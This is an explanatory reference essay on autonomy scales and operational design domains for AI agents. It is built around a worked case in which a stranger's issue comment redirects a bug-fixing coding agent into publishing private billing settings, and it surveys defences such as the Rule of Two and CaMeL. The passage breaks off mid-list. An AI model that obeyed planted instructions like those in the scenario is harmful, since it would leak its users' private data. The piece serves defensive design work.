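A label such as "Level 4" describes how a coding agent and its user divide the work. It helps to answer some questions that matter after an attack, but nobody promised that it would cover attacks, and it may seem to mean very little if a stranger's comment can redirect the agent. J3016's rule that a level is incomplete without a domain may settle whether the label is meaningful, but agent scales have copied that rule only in part.

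### How agent scales treat surroundings

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) states that there is no agreed autonomy scale for AI agents, or even an agreed definition of an agent. Existing scales differ most in how they treat an agent's environment.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user does. At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator who shares the work, at Level 3 a consultant who gives advice, and at Level 4 an approver who signs off on consequential actions and removes obstacles. At Level 5 the user is an observer, with only activity logs and an emergency off-switch. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent can do and where it works. For example, an agent that runs all day unsupervised with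 only a calculator has high autonomy but can do very little.

The scale defines the user as whoever makes the initial request. A stranger whose comment arrives halfway through the job is therefore not a user, and the scale has no other role for that person.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt J3016 into a scale from A.0 to A.5. At each step the system depends less on its "principal", the person or people it acts for. A separate scale, "efficacy", combines the kind of environment an agent works in with how much the agent can change it. The environment may be simulated, physical, or "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through people). The calendar agent fits none of these well, because it publishes code on a real website with no person in between. More importantly, the efficacy grades don't account for who can write in the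 agent's environment.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to score agents from their code without running them. Three raters scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework, on five attributes. Five of the ten got the highest autonomy score on both environment and human involvement, meaning they had free access to the internet and the local machine and never consulted a user. An agent gets a lower environment score if it runs in a container, which keeps it from altering the host machine. But AutoGen's container leaves internet access open by default, so the calendar agent could still read the stranger's comment and publish the billing settings from inside one.

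Of these scales, only NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* grades agents by where untrusted data can go. At Level 0, a request produces a single model call. At Level 1, it produces a fixed sequence of calls. At Level 2, the model chooses between branches at fixed points, and at Level 3 it freely decides what to do next and can loop back.

A Level 1 version of the calendar agent might read the issue, rewrite one named file, run the tests and submit the result. A hostile comment could spoil the fix, but it couldn't add a step that opens the billing settings. A Level 3 version with five tools has nearly 10 million possible sequences of ten calls, so nobody can check them all in advance. NVIDIA warns that once untrusted data enters a system, an adversary may control every later action. It also says a higher level is not in itself riskier, because the harm depends mostly on the tools.

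Other scales cover narrower subjects. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) adapts J3016's six levels to describe how responsibility for data work shifts from people to agents. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) sorts security threats by autonomy level and lists indirect prompt injection at its Level 1, so a low level on that scale does not indicate that an agent is safe.

### The case that a level loses its meaning

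J3016 avoids the word "autonomous", partly because in law it refers to self-government. SAE International explains that even the most advanced driving systems are not self-governing, since they follow their algorithms and "otherwise obey the commands of users". The levels depend on the assumption that driving systems behave this way.

An agent's autonomy level describes how much control the user has handed to it. If instructions in the agent's environment hijack it, whoever wrote them now directs how it uses that control.

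"Autonomy" can mean independence from supervision or independence from outside influence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the first sense, defining autonomy as how independently an agent acts without human intervention. An agent can be highly autonomous in this sense and still follow the instructions on every page it reads.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, which covers both meanings. Taken literally, this makes the calendar agent less autonomous when it obeys the stranger. But its grade on their scale wouldn't change, because the grades refer only to the principal's oversight.

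Security engineers often assume the worst about an injection. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) is a security framework for agents that run on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers. It assumes that a successful injection lets the attacker choose every tool the agent uses afterwards and the inputs to those tools. This assumption is deliberate, and many real injections achieve less. If it holds, the autonomy level describes what the attacker has gained, because the less an agent consults its user, the fewer chances people have to stop the attack.

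### The calendar agent with an approver or an observer

The value of a user's role is easier to judge if we imagine the leak of the billing settings with the developer in two different roles. In the first case, the developer is an approver who has told the agent to ask before it publishes anything. The agent doesn't have to ask before it opens files, because the developer has given it access to both repositories. In the second case, the developer is only an observer.

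| Step | Developer as approver | Developer as observer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the stranger's comment | No request | Entry in the log |
| Agent opens the private settings file | No request | Entry in the log |
| Agent submits the public pull request | Request, which the developer can refuse | Entry in the log; the file is now public |
| Agent goes on to other tasks | More requests | Off-switch can stop it |

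The approver has one good chance to prevent the leak. A developer who reads the whole change will wonder why a calendar fix includes billing settings, but one who sees only a request to submit the fix might well click "yes". Letting the agent decide which actions are serious enough to ask about would be even weaker protection, because the stranger could describe the settings as harmless sample data. Feng and colleagues list as open questions how an agent can know when to ask and how to keep approval from becoming "meaningless rubber stamping".

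Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that human approvers catch few dangerous commands. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell as they got used to clicking, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which software decides whether an action may go ahead, blocked 89% of the same commands.

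Using the human testers alongside auto mode would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just 6 that it allowed. Anthropic sells the product, and Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asked for more independent confirmation of its security claims, although he accepted that constant requests wear people down. The test also used clearly dangerous commands, and a billing file inside a working bug fix is probably harder to notice.

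An observer can't prevent this leak, because the file becomes public before the log is of any use. Afterwards, the developer can still find out which comment caused the leak, replace any passwords in the file and stop the agent before it does the same in another repository. An observer would do better against a slow attack, such as one that copies customer records over several days.

People also move from one role to the other over time. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Sometimes the product doesn't enforce the role. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "watch mode" that is supposed to keep the user watching while the agent is on sensitive sites. When Willison tried it on GitHub and a bank's site, the agent kept working after he switched to another application.

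Auto mode shifts the user from approving actions towards observing them, which is a step up in autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale. In Anthropic's test, it also stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as user approval did. A buyer who chose the lower level because it seemed safer would have had weaker protection.

### The case that a level survives

For cars, SAE International answers complaints of this kind by saying that makers assign levels and nobody measures them. No set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level, so the level expresses what the maker designed the feature to do. A Level 5 feature doesn't drop to Level 4 if it meets one road it can't handle. A person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still the fallback-ready user, but is performing that role badly.

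By the same reasoning, an agent designed for an approver still has that level after an attack, because the attack doesn't change the role the person was assigned. Knowing the level helps a company investigate the leak. If the developer was an approver, the company needs to know what the approval request showed and why the developer accepted it. If the developer was an observer, the company had decided that nobody would check the agent's work before publication, and it should probably review that decision instead of blaming the developer.

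This defence is limited because SAE International's examples involve a system or a user falling short in an assigned role, whereas prompt injection brings in someone who has no role. The level also remains valid partly because it guarantees so little. SAE International says that levels imply no judgement about performance and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, but most people who see a number on a product will assume otherwise.

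Feng and colleagues depart from J3016 here because they want to measure autonomy. They propose having an agent attempt a set of tasks without help and rating it Level 5 if it reaches a chosen score on all of them. If it falls short, a user helps a little more in each round until it passes, and the kind of help it needed determines its level.

A level measured in this way could change under attack. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and an agent working alone scores 93% on ordinary web pages. On pages with planted instructions, it scores 70% alone and 92% with an approver. The same agent would be at Level 5 on the ordinary pages and Level 4 on the hostile ones. The rating would depend on which pages the testers chose, and it would mislead anyone who didn't know which ones they used.

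### Employees who fall for phishing

In everyday use, an employee's autonomy is the discretion the employer has granted, and people don't expect an autonomous employee to be impossible to deceive. If an accountant who had approved payments alone for years paid a forged invoice, few people would conclude that the accountant had never worked independently.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as a kind of social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving something away, and likens it to phishing. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

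OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker acts for an employer but reads messages from people who may be lying. The employer expects some of the lies to work, so it uses other systems to cap refunds and flag suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same controls that a human worker would have in its position.

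The comparison fits some attacks well. OpenAI describes an email from 2025 that might also have fooled a busy person. It looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, listed a few plausible chores, and stated that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to send employee details to an outside address. The attack worked in half of the tests.

The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading, and there are at least two reasons to be wary of it. A deceived employee usually has a false belief, such as that the message came from the boss, while an agent may obey text that nobody would mistake for the boss's. Copies of one model also share their weaknesses, whereas a trick that fools one accountant may fail on the next, who can then warn the office.

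Even so, the comparison with employees shows that deception alone doesn't make an autonomy level meaningless. It also shows that employers set limits when they grant discretion. "She can approve refunds alone" is an incomplete job description unless it also gives the maximum amount and the customers it covers.

### A level and its conditions

SAE International's J3016 makes the same point about cars. It describes a system's role as "orthogonal" to the conditions in which the system performs it, so either can change without the other. Adaptive cruise control has the same role whether its maker intends it for high speeds, low speeds or both. The numbered levels combine role and conditions for simplicity.

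In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, Tan (2026) borrows the pairing of level and domain for AI that rewrites a computer system's code, and argues that tying Level 4 to a domain makes the definition usable instead of weakening it. Tan proposes that people keep control of such a system's purpose, as passengers choose their destination. Formally giving people that control does not protect the purpose from attackers, and Tan lists as an open problem that someone could steer what the system writes by feeding it a crafted workload.

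For the calendar agent, a pairing would separate two cases that have the same autonomy level if the developer is an observer in both. In one, the agent works on issues that only employees can write. In the other, anyone with a GitHub account can comment, so a stranger can plant an instruction. A company could reasonably accept an observer for the internal repository and insist on stronger controls for the public one.

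Feng and colleagues keep autonomy separate from environment in their scale, but they also propose a certificate that states an agent's highest permitted level for a particular environment and set of tools. The developer has to renew it if either changes, for example if the agent moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. It is less clear whether the developer would have to renew it if a company opened its issue tracker to the public. The software and tools would stay the same, so renewal would be required only if the certifier counted who can write in the tracker as part of the environment.

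*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes something similar for companies that use AI agents in security work. Its table gives each workflow an autonomy level, a responsible person and an expiry date for the permission. Expiry dates are sensible where attackers keep learning, because a permission that was reasonable when granted may not be reasonable six months later.

Role and conditions are less independent for agents than for cars, though. How hard it rains doesn't depend on whether a car has a driver, but an attacker who can tell which agents run unsupervised has good reason to target them. An agent that works alone for longer also reads more text from strangers. A company that moves an agent up a level may therefore make the agent's environment more hostile, and should review the domain at the same time.

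### "Cooperative rather than autonomous"

SAE International also objects to the word "autonomous" because a vehicle that relies on outside entities for important functions, such as collecting data, should be considered "cooperative rather than autonomous". This objection fits AI agents even better than cars.

By this standard, nearly every useful agent is cooperative, because it depends on text from outsiders and often on their instructions. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist prompt injection, gives the example of a website that tells the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox.

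The term "cooperative" is an improvement because it points to the dependence on outside entities that attackers exploit. It is also slightly misleading because it suggests that those entities are cooperating. J3016 doesn't discuss what to call a vehicle when an entity it depends on deliberately sends it false information.

### What Level 5 would require

Level 5 isn't restricted to a domain, so it is the only level where pairing the level with a domain doesn't help. A Level 5 car must handle any conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage. A similar rule might require an agent to handle any text that a typically skilled office worker could.

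This would be a modest standard in one respect. Typical office workers sometimes fall for phishing, so a Level 5 agent could occasionally be deceived and still qualify. OpenAI has aimed higher, saying that users should be able to trust its agent like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". It expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person, but says using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

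The human standard also fits text less well than it fits roads. A person and a car on the same street face the same ice, but a web page may contain hidden text that an agent reads and a person never sees. A typical worker's performance can't be the benchmark for handling text the worker doesn't see. The same problem arises with attacks that exploit quirks of a particular model that no person shares. A workable Level 5 would need a different standard for both kinds of attack.

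A Level 5 car can wait for a snowstorm to pass. An agent might also stop when it meets a thread full of hostile comments, if it recognises them, but waiting won't help because the comments will still be there.

Under J3016, whether a limit rules out Level 5 depends on the reason for it. A car confined to the United States for legal or business reasons can still be Level 5, but not if it is confined there because it can't handle foreign roads. By the same rule, an agent restricted to trusted websites because hostile ones might hijack it would be Level 4 at most.

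Agent scales define their top level differently from J3016. Feng and colleagues' Level 5 requires only that the user can't intervene except by switching the agent off, and they suggest that developing such an agent may be justified in a closed environment where its actions can't affect the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its abilities are limited and its goals are reliably the right ones. Under J3016, an agent that works only inside such an enclosure would be Level 4. A buyer who took "Level 5" in J3016's sense could therefore give open-web access to an agent that its developer had judged safe only in a sealed test environment.

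## What an operating domain for software agents would have to state

An operating domain for the calendar agent could list its repositories, programming languages and working hours, and the billing settings would still leak. The stranger's comment appeared in a listed repository, in plain English, on an ordinary working day. The domain would also have to state who can write to the agent and what their text may cause it to do.

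### J3016's definition, phrase by phrase

J3016 defines a domain as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system or feature" is designed to work. Operating conditions apply to agents unchanged, but the "given" system must be redefined. A carmaker sells a finished feature and decides its domain, whereas the calendar agent gets its abilities from several parties: one company supplies the model, another may supply the program around it, and the developer supplies the access token.

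*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment instead of a product. A deployment includes the model version, the surrounding program, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment and an accountable owner. An agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with credentials for live systems.

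The phrase "specifically designed to function" is harder to apply to agents. The truck functions if it drives safely to wherever the dispatcher sent it, because J3016 doesn't count choosing the destination as part of driving. By that standard the calendar agent also functioned, since it fixed the crash. For an agent, functioning has to include keeping to the purpose its user gave it.

"Environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" are easy to translate to software agents, but they restrict less. Geography becomes a list of websites and repositories, and time of day might become a ban on changes in the days before a release. A truck's route also limits who can get near the truck, whereas anyone with an account can write to a public issue thread. A website's absence from the list would not prove that the agent is unsafe there, because SAE International notes that limits may reflect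 business considerations such as expected revenue.

Weather has only rough counterparts for software agents. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) extends the concept of an operational design domain to software in general and gives the example of a simple connected device, designed to support 10 packets of data per second with network interference of up to −30 decibels. This kind of interference is like rain in that it hinders operation but isn't deliberate.

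A driving system's operating domain may depend on the "requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics", so its maker can require that something be absent. A software agent's domain could likewise require the absence of text written by outsiders. The repository's access settings would enforce this, much as barriers keep other traffic away from an airport shuttle.

That wording suits an agent that never deals with strangers better than one that does. A comment can be present and usefully describe a bug without giving its writer any right to direct the agent, and J3016 has no entry for that right.

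### Domains that others have proposed

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed an early operating domain for AI in general. Khlaaf argued that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable use, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. The proposed domain has five categories: application, people involved, attack surface, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and assets. An engineer filling it in would record where an attack could enter and what it could damage, but not who might attack or how hard they would try.

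Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an "operational envelope" with five parts: permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties, regulations and an autonomy level. In their example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag activity, file two kinds of report and refer cases to a person, but it may not approve loans. A run complies if every step uses a permitted action, stays within the listed subject areas, and meets the safety properties and regulations.

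A line planted in a customer's file might cause this agent to report the wrong person, and filing a report is a permitted action. Tuan and Sanyal include prompt injection among the tests they generate, so a tester might catch the problem, but the envelope has no entry for who wrote the file.

#### A domain for cyber-defence agents

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt the driving concept to agents that defend computer networks. They define the domain as

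ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

where A is the set of asset types, T the time windows, D the levels of data sensitivity and P the permitted responses. The product on the right contains every combination of the four. The domain is a subset, so it can leave some combinations out. An agent might have permission to isolate a test machine during normal operation but not a customer-facing service during maintenance.

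An extra condition can change what the domain allows in particular circumstances. For example, the basic domain might forbid the agent from isolating a production system, but the condition could temporarily allow it when there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent integrity check.

Kang and colleagues call the cyber environment adversarial and warn that attackers may target the logs and safeguards themselves. But none of the four dimensions describes an attacker, and both of their worked scenarios are false alarms. In one, the agent mistakes an approved bulk file transfer for ransomware. In the other, clocks drift after maintenance, so valid login codes fail and the agent locks out legitimate users. The paper analyzes these scenarios without measurements from a working security team.

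An attacker could exploit the flexible condition by imitating the signs of ransomware, which might widen the agent's domain and lead it to shut down a service. To guard against false alarms, Kang and colleagues recommend requiring two independent signs before the agent acts. This should also make forgery harder.

#### Reliability profiles for banks

Hsu and colleagues' Agent Reliability Profile is a short document for claiming that an agent works reliably within stated limits. It states the agent's autonomy tier, its domain, its permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls around it. The domain covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. The paper lists 52 candidate use cases, including dispute resolution and software development.

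If several agents work together, the domain also includes the channel between them, with its messages, delegated tasks and credential transfers. This improves on J3016, because one agent can pass a planted instruction to another. The test plan also calls for hostile inputs and instructions hidden in outside material. However, Hsu and colleagues leave the question of whether cybersecurity is adequate to other frameworks, and a Profile doesn't have to specify an assumed attacker.

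The example Profile for a coding agent resembles the calendar case. The agent may read code, run tests and open pull requests, but it may not merge changes, deploy software or access secrets. The Profile classes opening a pull request as an internal, reversible action, which is right for the bank's private code. In the calendar company's public repository, the same action publishes whatever the request contains. The Profile also includes the issue tracker in the domain without stating who can write in it.

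#### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats the domain as a certified subset of the situations an agent could meet. The subset covers physical layout, sensing, context, authorisation rules and social norms. Outside it, the guarantees that depend on it lapse, even if the agent can physically continue.

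An assume-guarantee contract promises a result with some probability, provided that an assumption holds. The paper stacks three of these. Its example is a care-home robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. The first layer checks the plan against the request and the rules. The second checks that the surroundings are within the domain, and blocks Room 15 because of a clinical procedure there. The third controls the robot's movements. If the layers keep their promises with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

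P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

Three layers at 99% each give at least 97%, even if their failures tend to coincide.

As with attack success rates, an attacker can undermine this calculation by changing the mix of situations behind each probability. Bensalem and colleagues say they deal mainly with safety and only briefly with security. They do note that their first layer checks the authority of human requests but not of messages from other agents. They propose another layer that traces those messages back to a verified person, which is close to an operating domain entry for who may give orders.

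#### A security paper that describes its attacker

Unlike these domains, *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegating work between agents, defines an attacker. This attacker can influence the model's output, retrieved content, users' documents, tool output and messages from other agents. The attacker cannot break into the systems that enforce policy, forge cryptographic signatures or operate across separate sessions.

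The assumption about sessions excludes attacks through stored memory, so a buyer whose agent keeps notes between sessions can see that the paper's guarantees don't cover that agent.

### Six entries that an agent's domain needs

An operating domain would have to state **who can write to each input**, which can change even when the software doesn't. A checklist helps because some inputs are easy to forget. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) lists seven boundaries where trust may fail, including those between an agent and its tools, its stored memory and its software suppliers.

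An operating domain would have to state what each source of text may direct an agent to do. *Bounded Agents* treats all retrieved content as data, never as authorisation. If a developer has authorised an agent to reproduce a crash, the agent can follow the bug report's instruction to set the time zone to Tokyo, but the report can't authorise it to open another repository.

**What the agent can read, change and send.** Most of the proposals cover this at least partly. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs agents, requires a manifest of readable documents, output targets, network addresses and tools. The agent cannot access anything the manifest omits. Reading and sending need separate entries because the billing settings leak required both.

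An operating domain would have to state **which combinations of inputs and outputs are barred**. Every step of the leak was within the agent's permissions, so separate lists of allowed inputs and outputs would not have prevented it. The subset in *SecODD* can bar combinations within a single action, but the leak took several actions, so an agent's domain also has to account for what the agent has already read. The *AgenticOS* manifest does this with rules that allow or deny the flow of data from a given source to a given destination, or require approval for it.

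An operating domain would have to state **what attacker the testers assumed**, because an attacker's access, effort and ability to adapt all affect what a test result means, as Anthropic's results with a better-trained attacking program showed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) offers a possible format, though it was designed to describe people who might misuse openly released models. It describes an attacker by six attributes, each divided into tiers. Tiers T₁–T₃, for example, cover time horizons of a month or less. The completed description limits how evaluators can design their tests, so they can't choose a weaker attacker without disclosing it.

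An operating domain for agents would have to state how long its evidence holds. Hsu and colleagues' Profile for their coding agent expires after one month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially. Bensalem and colleagues likewise require new estimates after a model update. A newly published attack doesn't directly trigger either rule, because it doesn't change the deployment. The domain should lapse in that case too, at least until someone has tried the attack on the deployment.

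### A revised definition

The following definition is this reference's own and comes from no standard:

An agent's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a deployment is designed and tested to keep to its user's purpose. It specifies who can write to each input, which instructions the agent may take from each source, and what the agent can read, change and send. It also specifies which combinations of these are barred, what attacker the testers assumed, and how long the evidence remains valid.

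The word "tests" departs from J3016, which defines a domain by what the maker designed a feature to do. An agent's domain needs tests because nobody can yet predict from the design alone how well the agent will resist hostile text.

The calendar company and the model's developer would have to fill in different parts of the definition. Only the company knows who can comment in its tracker, but it probably can't afford a specially trained attacking program. The developer can afford one but has never seen the tracker. Hsu and colleagues allow a vendor's assessment to support a Profile, but not to replace a claim about the deployment itself.

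### A domain sheet for the calendar agent

The sheet below covers the same agent, token and two repositories as before, with limits that would have blocked the leak. Its values are invented. The first part deals with inputs.

| Input | Who can write to it | What its text may direct |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The agent's operator | The agent's general conduct and limits |
| Request | The developer | Which bug to fix, within those limits |
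| Approved code and setup files | Employees, and outsiders whose changes an employee has accepted | How to build and test the app in an isolated environment |
| Issues, comments and unapproved code | Anyone with a GitHub account | Steps to reproduce a bug in the isolated environment |
| Outside packages and their documentation | Their maintainers | How to use approved versions in the isolated environment |
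| Tool descriptions | The toolmakers; an employee has checked a fixed copy | How to call each tool |
| Tool output and error messages | Anyone who wrote what the tool read | Nothing beyond what the original source may direct |
| Stored memory and other agents' messages | Nobody; this deployment has neither | Nothing |

The second part covers the remaining entries.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Deployment | One named version of the model and program, a fixed tool list, one access token and an accountable developer |
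| Purpose | Fix bugs that the developer assigns |
| Autonomy level | Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale: the developer approves consequential actions |
| Place and time | The company's two repositories, on working days, except during the two days before a release |
| Can read | The public repository and its issues; the private repository in separate jobs |
| Can change | A working copy of the code; package versions only with the developer's approval |
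| Can send | Pull requests, after the developer has seen every changed file; download requests to one package registry |
| Barred actions | Merging, deploying, changing permissions, and reading passwords or keys |
| Barred combinations | A job that has read an issue, comment or unapproved code cannot open the private repository; a job that has opened the private repository cannot read public issues, contact the package registry or publish anything |
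| Assumed attacker: access | Can post without limit from free accounts; cannot alter approved code or outside packages, or log in as an employee |
| Assumed attacker: effort | One month, with a private copy of the same agent to practise on |
| Assumed attacker: adaptation | Revises the attack after every failure |
| Evidence | No private data reached the public in 60 test scenarios, with 200 attempts in each |
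| Valid until | 30 days after the test, or sooner if the deployment changes, the people who can write to an input change, or someone publishes a relevant new attack |
| Outside these conditions | Publish nothing, save the work privately and alert the developer |

Under these rules, the agent can read the stranger's comment and reproduce the crash, but it can't then open the billing settings in the same job. The rules also allow the Tokyo instruction. A false claim that an older date library works better is still a problem, because the developer who has to approve the version change may believe it too.

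The evidence is weaker than "no private data" might suggest. By the rule of three, 60 clean scenarios are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5% in similar scenarios, against an attacker no better than the one assumed. The sheet's description of the attacker also leaves out someone who has tampered with an outside package, so a company worried about that risk would need another test before relying on the agent.

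### Objections to the wider domain

#### Nobody can observe a threat model

An agent reading a stranger's comment can't detect that it took a month to prepare, whereas a car can detect rain. Limits on the assumed attacker therefore don't meet ISO's requirement that every attribute have an objective measurement, and an agent can't enforce them in the way Level 3 and 4 features are expected to enforce their limits under J3016.

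Most entries on the sheet avoid this difficulty because a program can check them without judging anyone's intentions. It can check whether an issue tracker is public, which version of the model is running, what the current job has read and whether the test has expired. The assumed attacker is a different sort of entry, closer to the assumption in an assume-guarantee contract. It defines when the test result applies, and people can review it periodically.

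Automated vehicles also depend on some assumptions they can't check. An airport shuttle may not be able to recognise an intruder on its track, because its designers relied on a barrier to keep intruders out. But someone can inspect a barrier, while an attacker who puts in more effort than the domain assumes may leave no sign until the attack succeeds. The agent would then be outside its domain without anyone knowing. Even a carefully written domain therefore gives less assurance for an agent than for a truck.

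#### The list may never be complete

Engineers haven't completed the list for roads either. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, and that tests should cover the essential ones instead. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), experts usually draw up domains by hand early in development, and the work remains difficult. That paper builds them from data instead. An agent's operator could similarly use its logs to find forgotten inputs, though the logs wouldn't contain attacks that nobody has tried yet.

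An incomplete list is less dangerous if anything left out is prohibited. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in ASAM's domain format. Anything the maker doesn't list is outside the domain in restrictive mode and inside it in permissive mode. A maker can choose a mode for the whole domain or for individual attributes. Restrictive mode is safer for an agent's inputs and actions, because a tool the maker forgot to list is then unavailable instead of unlimited.

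The sheet lists inputs, writers and permissions, which are finite in a fixed deployment, rather than attacks, which have no natural end. This argument is weaker for agents that choose new tools while running. Hsu and colleagues propose that platforms for building agents offer only tools from a controlled registry and limit what any agent can do. They acknowledge that institutions with a mix of old systems may struggle to list every tool an agent can reach. They think such deployments should receive close scrutiny whatever their claimed autonomy tier.

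#### Useful agents have to read strangers' text

A domain that excluded all text written by outsiders would rule out public bug reports, customers' emails and most of the web. An agent that read only colleagues' documents would be safer, but many companies would have little use for it.

The calendar sheet allows the agent to read strangers' text but limits what the agent can do as a result. A research agent could instead be allowed to read any public website, but send its findings only to the user and open no private files. Reading hostile text is within both agents' domains, but neither agent has the combination of access that a stranger would need to make it send private data to the public.

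Even if the stranger had been right about the billing settings, these limits would have forced the agent to stop and leave the developer to investigate in a separate private job. The company would probably accept such interruptions if only a few bugs caused them, but if most did, the agent would be nearly useless. Counting the past bugs that needed both repositories would help the company decide whether to accept the limits.

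#### Security could stay in its own standard

Carmakers keep cybersecurity in separate standards, and Khlaaf gives a good reason for some separation. Safety work aims to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security work protects the system from attack. Methods for ranking software vulnerabilities are poorly suited to measuring the harm an AI system does to other people. An operating domain written to cover both safety and security might not cover either well.

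Separating safety from security works best when attacks arrive by a different route from ordinary work. Someone who breaks into a car's software doesn't usually do it through what the car's sensors detect on the road. But the calendar agent's attacker used the issue thread, which the agent had to read to fix the bug. The attack was also a safety problem because it harmed the agent's surroundings, including the customers whose company lost control of its billing settings. Khlaaf allows for such cases, noting that a threat can count as a type of hazard and a safety assessment can include a threat model.

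It would be sensible to leave the test methods to a security standard, which could specify how to train an attacking program, how many attempts to allow and who may run the test. The domain sheet would then need to state only the assumed attacker, the result and the expiry date. Without those entries, a buyer who reads "Level 4, public repositories" learns where the agent may work but not whether anyone has tested it against attacks from people who write there.

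## Limiting what untrusted text can make an agent do

Airport people movers qualify for Level 4 with fairly simple technology because, as SAE International notes, barriers keep the outside world off their track. An agent that fixes publicly reported bugs can't have the same barriers, because it has to read strangers' text. But the track also determines where a people mover can go, whatever happens beside it. In roughly the same way, several agent designs let hostile text in but restrict what the agent can do after reading it, so safety depends less on the model recognising an attack.

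### Two simple rules

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises people never to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out in one agent. If the calendar agent had lacked any one of these three, it could not have leaked the billing settings, however persuasive the stranger's comment was.

It is hard to block every way an agent can leak data. Any tool that makes web requests can carry data to an attacker, and so can an image that loads from an outside address or a link that the user clicks. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took, but no vendor can do this for users who combine tools from different companies.

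Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. The calendar company could follow the rule in three ways.

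| Property removed | Change to the calendar agent | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only issues and code that employees wrote | Automatic work on public bug reports |
| B | Its access token opens only the public repository | Fixes that need both repositories |
| C | It saves a draft, and the developer publishes it | Publishing without supervision |

Meta chooses the first option for a hypothetical coding agent that works on a company's internal systems. The agent's program filters everything it reads by author, and people review text that the filter wrongly excluded.

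An agent can also change configuration during a session. It might start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The calendar agent could then read the public issue and look at the billing settings afterward, as long as it could no longer publish or alter anything. The stricter domain sheet in the previous section required a separate job.

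In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition of "changing state", because an agent can do harm without stealing data. He later objected that the rule wrongly treats untrusted input plus the power to change things as safe when there is no private data. A calendar agent limited to the public repository could still add a security hole to the app if a stranger persuaded it to in a comment.

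Both rules give a firm guarantee against data theft if the agent really lacks the ability it is supposed to lack. That can be hard to confirm, as Cline found with its issue-sorting agent's shared storage. The third option in the table is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on the developer reading the draft, and Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous requests.

### A plan that strangers can't edit

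The two rules treat an agent as a single unit, so everything it does after reading one hostile comment is suspect. Information-flow control is more precise because it tracks individual pieces of data. The best-known example for agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on Willison's proposal to split an agent into two models, one that acts and one that reads untrusted text.

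Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a small example. A user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at 3 pm, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the channel's messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send Bob the message.
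2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them where the planning model can't see them.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the messages and returns an email address. It has no tools, so all it can do is supply a value.
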